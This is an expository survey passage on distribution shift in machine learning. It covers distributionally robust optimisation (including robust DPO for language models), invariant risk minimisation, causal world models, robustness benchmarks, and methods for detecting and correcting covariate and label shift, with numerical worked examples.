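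Regularisation changed the outcome because it stopped the networks from fitting all the training data, so they had to do badly on some of it. The strong penalty on large parameters was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one, and early stopping ended training after a few passes through the data. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM fitted only 35.7% of its worst training group, while group DRO fitted 97.5%. Average test accuracy usually fell slightly under DRO, for example from 94.6% to 91.8% on CelebA with early stopping. The strong penalty alone made ERM much less accurate on its worst group, so a developer who adds it for safety but keeps the ordinary objective may do harm.

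Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples, where C is a constant the designer chooses. This adds C/10 to the loss of a group of 100 pictures but only C/100 to that of a group of 10,000, so training gives the small group more weight. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the change raised accuracy on the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5% and reduced average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

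### When a robust classifier is just an ordinary one

A φ-divergence set can be defined without the work of naming groups, but Hu and colleagues proved that for classification, training against one often produces the same model as ERM. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the model with the lower average error also has the lower worst-case error, unless the adversary is strong enough to raise the worst-case error to 100%.

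Models A and B show why. If the adversary can multiply the weight of any individual picture by up to 10, it can raise the share of pictures that model A gets wrong from 2.9% of the usual mix to 29%. The same strategy raises model B's error to 51.5%. DRO therefore picks A, just as ERM does, and the difference between day and night doesn't affect the choice. If the same limit applies to whole groups instead, the adversary can raise the share of night pictures from 5% to 50%. The errors are then 11% for A and 6.5% for B, so DRO picks B.

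Engineers usually train with a smoother loss than 0 or 1 because it is easier to minimise. Hu and colleagues extended the result to common losses of this kind. With unlimited data and no limit on the form of the model, DRO has a solution whose predictions match those of the best classifier for the training distribution. With limited data and two classes, any model at which DRO training comes to rest is also a resting point of ERM with a loss that rises more steeply for bad mistakes. The steeper loss can do harm if someone has labelled an empty road "obstacle", because a good model has a high loss on that picture and the adversary gives the picture extra weight. When a model predicts a quantity, however, such as the distance to an obstacle, designers may use the same loss in training and testing. DRO can then provide real robustness, though it remains sensitive to outliers.

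Hu and colleagues' remedy is to tie the weights together within groups that the user specifies, such as classes or the places where the data came from. For φ(t) = (t − 1)² and a moderate δ, the worst-case risk then has a simple form:

average error + √δ × standard deviation of the groups' errors.

With δ = 0.5, this comes to 5.67% for model A and 5.61% for model B. At this δ, the night share can rise to 20.4%, just past the point where B becomes better.

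They tested the remedy with simple linear models on standard datasets. On a letter-recognition dataset, protection against changes in class frequency cut the worst-case error from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the average error from 14.3% to 19.3%. On a dataset of satellite images, it raised the average error from 25.2% to 32.2% and did not improve the worst case. Unrestricted DRO did worse than ERM on both measures for the satellite images.

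### The charge of excessive caution

Critics of DRO object that it trains models for worst cases that will not happen. Sagawa and colleagues accept this for general sets such as a divergence ball, and propose using named groups to keep the worst case realistic. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) recommends defining the set by Wasserstein distance instead of divergence. In its numerical test, the worst distribution in a Wasserstein set was more plausible than the one in a divergence set. Designers can also shrink the set as their data grow, but DRO then works mainly as a regulariser. It protects a model against chance patterns in a small sample, but not against a change in conditions such as the arrival of winter.

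The criticism is really about the choice of set. In the example, model B makes 2.25 more mistakes than model A per 100 pictures on the usual mix. Those extra mistakes bring no benefit if the night share never exceeds 20%, but they are well worth accepting if the owner starts working late shifts. A designer who has no idea what the future night share will be can't calculate which model to choose.

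### Setting a target instead of a radius

Robust satisficing starts from the observation that people find it easier to name an acceptable loss than a radius in a space of distributions. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, describe the method, which other researchers had proposed in 2023. The designer sets a target τ somewhat above the lowest average loss that any model achieves on the training data. The method then looks for the model with the smallest k for which

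E_q[ℓ] − τ ≤ k × W(q, p̂) for every distribution q,

where p̂ is the distribution of the training examples. The number k is called the fragility. The loss may exceed the target as conditions move away from the training data, but only in proportion to the distance. No distribution is excluded, and a distant one simply has a looser limit. To check the condition, a computer can run the same picture-by-picture search as in the dual form of DRO, with k as the price of movement.

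For simplicity, distance here is the change in the night share. With a target of 6%, model A exceeds the target by 14 points when every picture is taken at night, a change of 0.95 in the share, so its fragility is 14 / 0.95, or about 14.7. Model B exceeds the target by 2 points, for a fragility of about 2.1, so the method picks B. With a target of 4%, the method picks A despite its fragility, because B already errs on 5.15% of the usual mix and is ruled out. A manufacturer could discuss whether 4% or 6% is acceptable without knowing any statistics. In numerical experiments, Li, Xu and Zhan also found robust satisficing less sensitive to its setting than DRO.

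The two methods are closely related. For certain convex problems, a designer can choose the radius and the target so that both give the same solution, as Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, report from earlier work. Their own paper bounds how far each method's loss in deployment can exceed the lowest achievable there. Let p be the training distribution and q the deployment distribution, and let L limit how fast the loss can change as an example moves. Apart from terms for sampling error and for the difference in difficulty between p and q, the bounds are:

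| Method | Effect of the shift | Cost of caution |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | L × W(p, q) | 0 |
| DRO with radius r | L × distance from q to the nearest distribution within r of p | Rise in the loss of the best training model in the worst case within r |
| Robust satisficing | k × W(p, q), with k no greater than L | Amount by which the target exceeds the lowest average training loss |

A larger radius brings the protected set closer to q but increases the loss from being cautious. Earlier bounds for DRO only got worse as the radius grew, which made it hard to see why anyone would choose a large one. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whereas an earlier bound for satisficing shrank in proportion to n^(−1/d) for data with many dimensions d. With ten dimensions, halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data under the old rate and four times as much under the new one.

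A toy problem in the paper shows the trade-off. The designer chooses a number x between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − xz|, and z is always 1 in the training data. ERM chooses x = 1 and has no loss. Robust satisficing with a target of 0.6 chooses x = 0.4 and has a loss of 0.6. If z shifts to 3, the loss becomes 2 for ERM and 0.2 for satisficing. DRO with any radius below 1 also chooses x = 1, so it does no better than ERM. Its bound is never lower than ERM's in this problem, because any amount the radius subtracts for the effect of the shift is added back as loss from caution.

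The comparison favours DRO when designers know the size of a shift but not its direction, since they can set the radius to that size. Satisficing can have the smaller bound on the loss when they know the direction but greatly underestimate the size. But a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller loss, and both results need information about a shift that has not happened yet. The theory also assumes that the loss changes gradually as an example changes, which is not true of a plain count of errors.

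### Robust training of language models

Researchers have also applied DRO to the training that follows a language model's initial training on text. Jian and Yang cite versions of group DRO from 2024, and Wasserstein and KL versions followed in 2025. A common method for this stage of training is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt with a label for the preferred one. It raises the probability of the preferred answer y⁺ relative to the other answer y⁻. If π is the model's probability for an answer and π₀ that of a fixed reference model, the margin is

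m = β × [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))],

and training minimises the average of log(1 + exp(−m)). This is ERM, so it favours the preferences that are most common in the data, and future users may have others.

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) developed two robust versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), one based on Wasserstein distance and the other on KL divergence. The Wasserstein version adds a penalty when small changes to an example would greatly change the loss. The KL version weights each example in proportion to exp(loss/τ), where τ is here a temperature that controls how much the weights differ. In one test, they trained small models on preferences for text expressing fear and evaluated them as the preference moved towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best near the training preference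 and then declined, while both robust versions remained stable.

Their guarantee is weaker than the one for ordinary DPO. The bound on the error in the model's parameters shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four. No one yet knows whether a better analysis could close the gap.

On a public set of benchmarks, the KL version raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 and its mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22, but its multistep reasoning score fell from 0.44 to 0.36. Some of the gain may be due to a weak baseline. In Jian and Yang's experiments, ordinary DPO on the same base model scored 0.754 for instruction following and 0.195 for mathematics, close to Xu and colleagues' robust results. The training procedures differed, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

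Jian and Yang's own method, TPO, protects against an adversary that can simultaneously change the proportions of user groups, alter the numerical representation of a prompt, and flip a share s of the preference labels. To protect against flipped labels, TPO adds s × m to the loss whenever the margin m is positive. In ordinary DPO, increasing the margin on a pair always reduces the loss, but the new loss is lowest at m = log((1 − s)/s). For s = 5%, that is about 2.9, which corresponds to 95% confidence in the label.

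The main test applied all three changes together to a dataset of emotional text. On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, ordinary DPO predicted preferences with 82.6% accuracy on average and 76.4% on the worst group, while TPO reached 85.3% and 79.9%. The Wasserstein method of Xu and colleagues came close to TPO, with 84.2% and 78.8%. Protecting groups alone didn't improve on ordinary DPO, with 82.1% and 76.1%. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the Wasserstein method did slightly worse than ordinary DPO on both measures. These models are very small by 2026 standards, and the researchers created the shifts themselves, for example by replacing words in the prompts with synonyms.

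On the public benchmarks, TPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score from 75.4% to as much as 79.6%, and most other scores changed by about a point or less. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) extends the group approach to training models to reason.

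## Learning stable relations, and how trained models fare under real shifts

DRO prepares a model for the worst case in a set that its designers chose. Another line of research compares known conditions to find relations that hold in all of them, in the hope that these will also hold in conditions nobody has recorded.

The standard example is a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed that a recognition system correctly labelled a cow in a pasture with a score of 0.99, but missed or mislabelled cows on beaches. They also trained models on pictures from a few camera traps, which photograph passing wildlife automatically, and found that the models did poorly at new locations.

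In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues trace the problem to how engineers prepare data. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but varies in strength, while a cow's shape stays the same. Engineers usually pool and shuffle their pictures, which destroys the evidence that shape is the more stable feature. Arjovsky and colleagues keep the sources apart and treat each as an environment.

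### Invariant risk minimisation

Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns a picture into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. With R_e for the risk in environment e, the objective is

min over Φ and w of Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.

The condition excludes grass as a feature, because the best use of grass differs between the two countries. It is hard to satisfy in practice, since every environment adds an optimisation problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

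min over Φ of Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ produces the final score and w is only a multiplier. The slope shows how much multiplying every score by slightly more than 1 would change the loss in an environment. It is zero when no such rescaling would lower the loss. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

A hypothetical obstacle detector has two cues, the outline of what lies ahead and yellow paint on the road. The label is +1 for an obstacle and −1 for a clear road, and the loss is half the squared difference between score and label. The outline agrees with the label in 75% of pictures in each of two cities, while paint agrees in 80% of pictures in the first city and 90% in the second. The best scores for a rule based on paint are ±0.6 in the first city and ±0.8 in the second. With a compromise of ±0.7, the rule's losses in the two cities add up to 0.51, compared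 with 0.75 for the best rule based on the outline, so ERM selects paint over the outline.

The slopes for the paint rule are 0.07 and −0.07, so its penalty is λ × 0.0098, while the outline rule has no penalty. With λ = 100, the totals are 1.49 for paint and 0.75 for the outline, so IRMv1 selects the outline rule. In a third city where paint agrees with the label in only 10% of pictures, the paint rule is wrong on 90% of them and the outline rule is still wrong on 25%. Group DRO would not have helped, because the paint rule has the lower error in both training cities and therefore the lower worst-case error.

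Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured pictures of handwritten digits, with colour in place of the paint and the same percentages. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels were flipped, so no rule based on the digits alone could exceed 75%. ERM was right on 87.4% of the training pictures but only 17.1% of the test pictures, where the link between colour and label was reversed. IRM scored 70.8% on the training pictures and 66.9% on the test pictures. A network given the digits in grey scored 73.0% on the test pictures.

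### What IRM assumes and where it fails

IRM works only if one relation stays the same everywhere and the misleading relations vary between training environments. Two random halves of one dataset can't serve as environments because the misleading relations are the same in both. Similarly, if every city in the training data painted its car parks the same way, nothing in the data would lead IRM to reject paint as a cue. Even if IRM learns to rely on outlines instead, it will fail when snow hides them.

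Arjovsky and colleagues' proof that IRM finds the stable relation covers only a linear setting and requires a number of environments that grows with the size of the representation. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, for a linear model of the data, IRM succeeds if there are more training environments than dimensions of misleading features, and otherwise relies on those features. A designer with pictures from ten cities, whose backgrounds vary in fifty independent ways, would have far too few environments. For nonlinear models, they proved that a predictor can come close to satisfying the IRM objective and look almost ideal on the training data, yet behave like an ERM model once conditions differ enough. Its accuracy is close to zero where the misleading relations are reversed.

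IRMv1 can fail even with unlimited data from unlimited environments. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, used a problem with two cues like the one above. Suppose the outline agrees with the label in 90% of pictures, and paint in 80% in one city and 75% in the other. Their calculated losses are:

| Method | City with 80% | City with 75% | New city with 10% |
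|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM as defined | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear classifier | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The last row is the form that IRMv1 approximates. Its rule gives a score of about ±0.96 when the cues agree and ±0.29 when they conflict, so it depends on paint even more than the ERM rule does. But no rescaling of these scores would lower the loss in either training city, so the slopes are zero and the rule incurs no penalty for depending on paint.

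Overfitting is a further difficulty with large networks. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) illustrates this with the task of telling cows from camels. With enough background features, a model can fit every training example from the background alone. Its training error is then zero in every environment, so a penalty calculated from training error may fail to rule it out. Overfitting also cancelled most of the benefit of group DRO in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

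Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) reported more favourable results for invariant risk minimization (IRM) in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They kept a small pretrained language model fixed and trained only a final layer. They added misleading cues to the texts, varied the cues' strength between two training environments, and reversed them in the test. IRM beat standard empirical risk minimization (ERM) in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data. When the task was to identify people's professions from their biographies, with gender as the misleading cue, mean accuracy after the reversal was 78.8% with IRM and 43.4% with ERM.

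The researchers knew the cue in each case and built the environments to expose it. Grunenwald and colleagues recount that an earlier study found little benefit from using natural genres of text as environments, and more from constructing environments that differed in a known bias. An engineer who suspects that yellow paint is the cue can collect such data, but might then be able to remove the cue by hand. IRM is most useful when the engineer knows that some cue varies between sources but not which one.

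### Must a robust agent have learned a causal model?

IRM is designed to find one stable relation. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) conclude that an agent needs a causal model to adapt to many different shifts. A causal model records which variables affect which others and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict the effects of changing a variable.

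Their theorem concerns local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on other variables, such as forcing it to snow. Suppose an agent makes the best possible decision under every such intervention and every random mixture of them. Then, for almost all decision problems that meet two conditions, someone who knew only those decisions could reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences the agent's utility.

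A small example shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. A car with no view of the road must brake, at a cost of 1, or drive on, at a cost of 10 if there is an obstacle. Braking is best when the probability of an obstacle exceeds 10%. An experimenter places an obstacle on the road with probability q, tells the car the value of q, and otherwise leaves the road alone. If the car switches to braking at q = 6.25%, the natural probability p of an obstacle must satisfy

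0.0625 + 0.9375 × p = 0.1,

so p is 4%. The experimenter can then make it snow and repeat the test. A different switching point would show that snow affects how often obstacles appear.

Richens and Everitt also show that for an imperfect agent, whose expected utility is never more than δ below the best possible, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under these shifts.

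The theorem's two conditions are that the best decision depends on the environment's distribution, as it does for the car, and that the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its utility. The second condition holds for a classifier that labels pictures, but not for a controller whose braking changes the car's next position. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned problems, such as one where a variable changes only the spread of the outcomes, not their average. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred.

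The theorem does not show how to train such an agent, and it does not imply that an agent that copes with a few shifts has a causal model. Model A could handle day and night equally well without one. The theorem also does not cover selection bias or changes to which variables make up the environment. It therefore excludes new kinds of objects that the causal model has no variable for, and many unforeseen inputs are of this kind.

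Later work relaxes the setting. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers agents that face new goals instead of new environments, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that must infer from experience which environment they are in. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that it is unrealistic to expect a globally valid model, since an agent often succeeds with a completely wrong model of whatever is irrelevant to its task. This makes useful agents easier to build, but what was irrelevant in training may matter after a shift.

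### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

Whatever method designers use, they need to measure whether it worked. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% after a shift with one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The 90% model is still slightly better after the shift, but it loses 14 points and the other loses only 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they define effective robustness as

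ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies before and after the shift, and β gives the accuracy after the shift that ordinary models with the same acc₁ typically reach.

Taori and colleagues don't give a baseline for their example, so suppose that ordinary models with 80% accuracy before the shift reach 70% after it, and those with 90% reach 80%. The model that falls from 80% to 75% then has an effective robustness of 75 − 70 = 5 points, and the one that falls from 90% to 76% has 76 − 80 = −4 points. If ordinary models reached 74% and 75% instead, both models would have an effective robustness of 1 point. So we can't tell which model is more robust from the size of the fall alone.

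Effective robustness can also rise while a model gets worse, if accuracy before the shift falls far enough. In one test on similar video frames, models trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But for a widely used type of network, this training lowered accuracy after the shift by 8.5 points on average. Taori and colleagues therefore want a method to improve both effective robustness and accuracy after the shift.

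They applied these measures to 204 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in 213 test conditions. Some conditions used pictures altered with effects such as simulated fog or snow, and others used unaltered pictures from new sources. Robustness to the altered pictures at best weakly predicted robustness to the unaltered ones, and most special training methods gave no effective robustness on the unaltered pictures. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. Three models trained this way gained between 1.1 and 2.1 points on newly collected photographs, but another, trained on 300 million pictures, scored 0.23 points below the baseline.

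Results on two benchmarks from 2021 were similarly discouraging for special training methods. Koh and colleagues built WILDS from naturally occurring shifts between data sources and between subgroups. Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM and several other methods showed no consistent advantage over standard training (ERM) on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods for unseen environments in a test suite called DomainBed. According to Kamath and colleagues, ERM with modern networks and data augmentation performed as well in that comparison as the best methods available.

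### Why a good score may hide a shortcut

A model that relies on a misleading cue can still do well on a benchmark, although these comparisons assume it will do badly. Suppose paint agrees with the label in 85% of the pictures from a new test city. The paint rule then scores 85% and the outline rule 75%, so the test ranks them in the wrong order for anyone who worries about roads without paint. The outline rule would score higher only if paint agreed with the label in fewer than 75% of the pictures.

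Grunenwald and colleagues found the same pattern in film reviews. They inserted Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive training reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. The test set combined reviews with no added name, a helpful name or a misleading name. ERM classified 73.9% of these reviews correctly, and IRM with a strong penalty 70.4%. But ERM's accuracy fell from 87.0% when the name was helpful to 57.4% when it was misleading, while IRM's fell only from 72.6% to 67.1%. The combined score alone would have ranked ERM higher, even though it depended more on the names.

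Broad pretraining, or initial training on a very large and varied dataset, has changed the problem but not removed it. The ImageNet results suggest that more varied data improves robustness more than a special objective does, and Dietterich reached a similar view of foundation models. But in the text experiments, ERM still learned the misleading cues on top of a pretrained model. Pretraining can supply features for both the stable relation and the shortcut, and later training determines which the model uses. The language model in those experiments was small, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

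It is also harder to tell what counts as a shift for a broadly trained model. A photograph of a cow on a beach was unusual for a 2018 system, but a model trained on billions of internet pictures has probably seen many. A high score on such photographs then shows that the developers widened the training distribution. The wider training is valuable to users, but the score is little evidence of how the model would respond to something new to it.

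### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) deals with part of this difficulty by using newly written questions and keeping 432 of the 544 unpublished. Most people find the questions easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. Of the 18 models in the main comparison, 16 came out after the researchers had finished collecting the questions.

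Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model with five right answers has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but its chance of four right answers is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying this chance over the four questions of a family gives the probability that all 16 answers are right. This is close to Kästner's condition that similar inputs should receive the same answer, except that here the answers must also be correct.

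The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the stricter measure. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have scored only about 70% (0.978¹⁶) on the stricter measure, but they clustered on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly and half from answers that varied between tries.

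Small changes to a question sometimes had a large effect on the error rate. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions together produced 11. In 8% of all wrong answers, the model solved a well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of using the detail that the question had changed. Image classifiers make a similar mistake when they identify a cow by the grass around it.

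Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to reduce them. Lowering the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon cut its score on the strict measure by 42.4 points for mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3.1 points for visual questions, which people found easiest.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions on which at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so these figures don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday use. People answered only the original questions, once each, and were right 90.8% of the time, so there is no human score on the strict measure. The questions were new examples of familiar tasks, such as counting and reading signs, rather than new kinds of task.

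### Robots whose surroundings change

Conditions can also change while a robot is working. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects on a table, and many systems now score close to 100% on it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) starts from the observation that, with some of these systems, a robot still made the grasping movement when researchers removed the object it was supposed to pick up. It also moved almost exactly as before when they replaced the instruction with meaningless symbols. This shows that a system can succeed on the original tasks without relying on the object or the instruction, though the researchers note that it does not prove memorisation.

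The new benchmark has 22 kinds of change that are in place before a task starts, such as a different camera position, and 20 that occur during the task, such as an object moving. People checked every altered task in six rounds to make sure it was still possible. The researchers tested 17 robot policies, the programs that choose a robot's movements, on eight tasks held out for evaluation.

Under the original conditions, the policies succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of attempts. Changes made before the task lowered success by about 32 percentage points on average, and changes during it by 26.5. The policies' ranking also changed, with FastWAM doing better than π0.5 under the original conditions (97.8% against 93.3%) but worse when conditions changed during the task (70.1% against 73.8%).

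Combined changes were much harder. π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% of attempts under one change and 92.5% under another. If the two had caused failures independently, it would have succeeded in about 65% of attempts under both, but it succeeded in only 12.5%. The other four policies tested on this combination scored between 9.2% and 12.9%. The evaluation had eight tasks, so scores this close to one in eight may mean that the combination makes all but one task nearly impossible for any current policy. Whether or not that is the cause, the drop could not be predicted from tests of one change at a time.

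Extra training on the changes raised π0.5's average success from 47.9% to 70.1%. The model received ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks, covering five types of change, and was tested on tasks left out of this training but with the same types of change. With an obstacle in the robot's path, success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%, but with an altered camera it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

### What a score says about conditions nobody listed

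A benchmark can include only conditions that somebody thought of. If performance were similar across all of them, the scores might still help predict performance under other conditions. In the ImageNet study, accuracy on the usual test predicted accuracy on several new collections of photographs very well, so a developer had some reason to expect the same for another collection of that sort.

In the robot results, MolmoAct2 had the highest average success of the 17 policies under changes made before the task. It succeeded in 64% to 95% of attempts in five of the six categories of change, but never succeeded in the sixth, a change to how the robot executes its movements. Another policy succeeded in 86.7% of attempts in that category, so the tasks were possible. If the benchmark's designers had not thought of that category, the other five scores would not have revealed MolmoAct2's complete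 failure.

Model A's designers could run the same check on purpose. They could leave all the fog pictures out of training, predict the error in fog from the errors by day, by night and in rain, and then compare the prediction with the actual error. A large miss would be a good reason not to trust any prediction about snow. A small miss would be weaker evidence that such predictions can be trusted, because fog is a condition that somebody thought of.

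## Adapting once data from the new conditions arrive

Robust training and invariant features must prepare a car's model for snow before the car first drives in it. Afterward, the car's makers have pictures of snow and can use them to change the model. The *Distribution shift* chapter of Varshney's textbook (Manning) covers robustness, which designers must build in before the shift, separately from adaptation, which uses data from after it. The chapter's fictional phone company, Wavetel, expands from India into several African countries and offers credit there. On its first day in a new country, it has no local borrowers to learn from, so its credit model has to be robust. A year later, it has local applications and repayments and can adapt the model.

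Slides from the University of Maryland (2020) call the two approaches proactive and reactive. The reactive approach doesn't require forecasting the shift, but the old model keeps making mistakes until enough new data arrive and someone notices that they differ from the old data.

### Noticing that a stream of data has changed

Because 5% of model A's training pictures were dark, a single dark picture isn't evidence of a shift, but forty in a hundred are. *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) distinguishes detecting single unfamiliar inputs from detecting differences between whole distributions. Detecting a difference between distributions can help a developer decide when to withdraw a model and retrain it.

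A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between an old and a new sample would be if both came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one number per picture, such as its brightness. Its statistic is

D = max over b of |F_old(b) − F_new(b)|,

where F(b) is the share of pictures with brightness b or less. With n pictures in each sample, chance alone pushes D above about 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time. Suppose every night picture is darker than every day picture. A rise in night driving from 5% to 40% then gives a D of 0.35, which exceeds the threshold with about 30 pictures in each sample. A rise from 5% to 7% would take about 9,250.

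The threshold assumes independent pictures, and thirty frames from one tunnel would set off the alarm, so engineers should draw the sample from many trips. Very large samples can also set it off over changes that barely affect the error. With a million pictures in each sample, a change of 0.2 percentage points in the night share is statistically significant, though it adds less than 0.04 points to model A's error.

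Measuring brightness would not reveal a new lens or a new kind of road surface. A more general test is to train a classifier to tell old pictures from new ones, then check it on pictures held back from its training. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than guessing, which is right 50% of the time on an equal mixture of old and new pictures. After the move to 40% night driving, a classifier that labels every night picture "new" and every day picture "old" is right on 40% of the new pictures and 95% of the old ones, or 67.5% of an equal mixture.

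Developers can look for shift at any point from the data to the predictions, according to *Distribution shift*, a set of University of Pennsylvania lecture notes. But a change in the inputs may be harmless, and concept shift may not change the inputs. Developers can only be sure whether the model is doing worse by comparing its predictions with actual outcomes, which tend to come late. If the manufacturer labels 500 pictures a month by hand, it should find about 15 errors under the old mix and 46 under the new one, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But if the labelling takes another month, the car may drive for two months before anyone sees the error count. Banks face the same delay with card fraud, because customers can take a month or more to dispute a payment.

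### Reweighting old examples

When a test on the inputs shows more night driving, the makers can estimate model A's new error without labelling a single new picture. The University of Pennsylvania's *Distribution Shift* (2024), a lecture on the same subject, derives the correction, which is called importance weighting. The expected loss in deployment equals a weighted expected loss in training:

E_deploy[ℓ(f(x), y)] = E_train[w(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y)], with

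w(x, y) = p_deploy(y | x) p_deploy(x) / (p_train(y | x) p_train(x)).

Under covariate shift p(y | x) is the same in both distributions and cancels, which leaves w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x). Each night picture therefore gets a weight of 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, and each day picture 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63. The weighted error is

0.95 × 0.63 × 2% + 0.05 × 8 × 20% = 9.2%,

the same figure that model A reaches on the new mix. The makers can also train on the weighted loss. Given the choice between model A and model B from the earlier comparison, weighted ERM would now pick B, with an error of 6.2%.

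The correction has a price in precision, because a few pictures now count for a great deal. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For 10,000 training pictures, the formula gives about 2,800, but it doesn't account for where the errors lie. Model A makes a large part of its errors on the 500 night pictures, so the estimate of 9.2% is only about as precise as one from 1,300 labelled pictures of the new mix.

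Here the weights followed from two known percentages. In general nobody knows p(x) for pictures, but the classifier that separates old from new supplies the ratio. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the procedure:

1. Mark the training pictures −1 and an equal number of new, unlabelled pictures +1.
2. Train a logistic regression to tell them apart. Its score h(x) gives the probability that x is new as 1 / (1 + exp(−h(x))).
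3. Weight each training picture by exp(h(x)), or by a constant c if that is smaller.
4. Retrain the original model with these weights.

In an equal mixture of old and new pictures, a night picture is new with probability 0.40 / 0.45, or 8/9. The odds that it is new are therefore 8 to 1, so its weight is 8. Capping the weights at c makes the estimate more stable but less accurate. With c = 4 and the weights rescaled to average 1, the effective sample size rises to about 5,400, but the estimated error falls to 6.5%, well below the true 9.2%.

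The method still fails on snow, because there are no snowy training pictures to reweight, and the failure is easy to miss. In the earlier mix of 85% day, 5% night and 10% snow, day pictures get a weight of 0.89 and night pictures a weight of 1. The weighted error is 2.7%, which leaves out every mistake made in snow. The warning sign is that the weights average 0.9 instead of 1, because the 10% of pictures with snow are not represented. Software that rescales the weights to average 1 removes this warning and reports an error of 3.0%. The classifier in step 2 could pick out the snowy pictures almost perfectly, but the makers would learn from this only that something had changed.

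### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift the weight depends only on the label, w(y) = p_deploy(y) / p_train(y). The difficulty is that the new labels are missing. *Environment and Distribution Shift* recovers their proportions from the model's own mistakes. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry cᵢⱼ is the share of examples of class j that the model assigns to class i. Developers measure it on old, labelled data. If μ holds the shares of each prediction on new data and p the unknown shares of each class, then

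C p = μ, so p = C⁻¹ μ.

Return to the disease with a prevalence of 1%, and suppose a test flags 90% of sick people and 5% of healthy ones. It used to flag 5.85% of patients and now flags 13.5%. If π is the new prevalence,

0.90 π + 0.05 (1 − π) = 0.135,

which gives π = 10%. Each sick person in the training data gets a weight of 10 and each healthy person about 0.91. The clinic has detected and measured an epidemic from unlabelled results, and the matrix has only four entries however complicated the patients' records are.

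A weak test makes the estimate unstable. Here a one-percentage-point error in the share of flagged patients moves the estimate by about 1.2 points. If the test flagged 55% of the sick and 45% of the healthy, the same error would move it by ten points.

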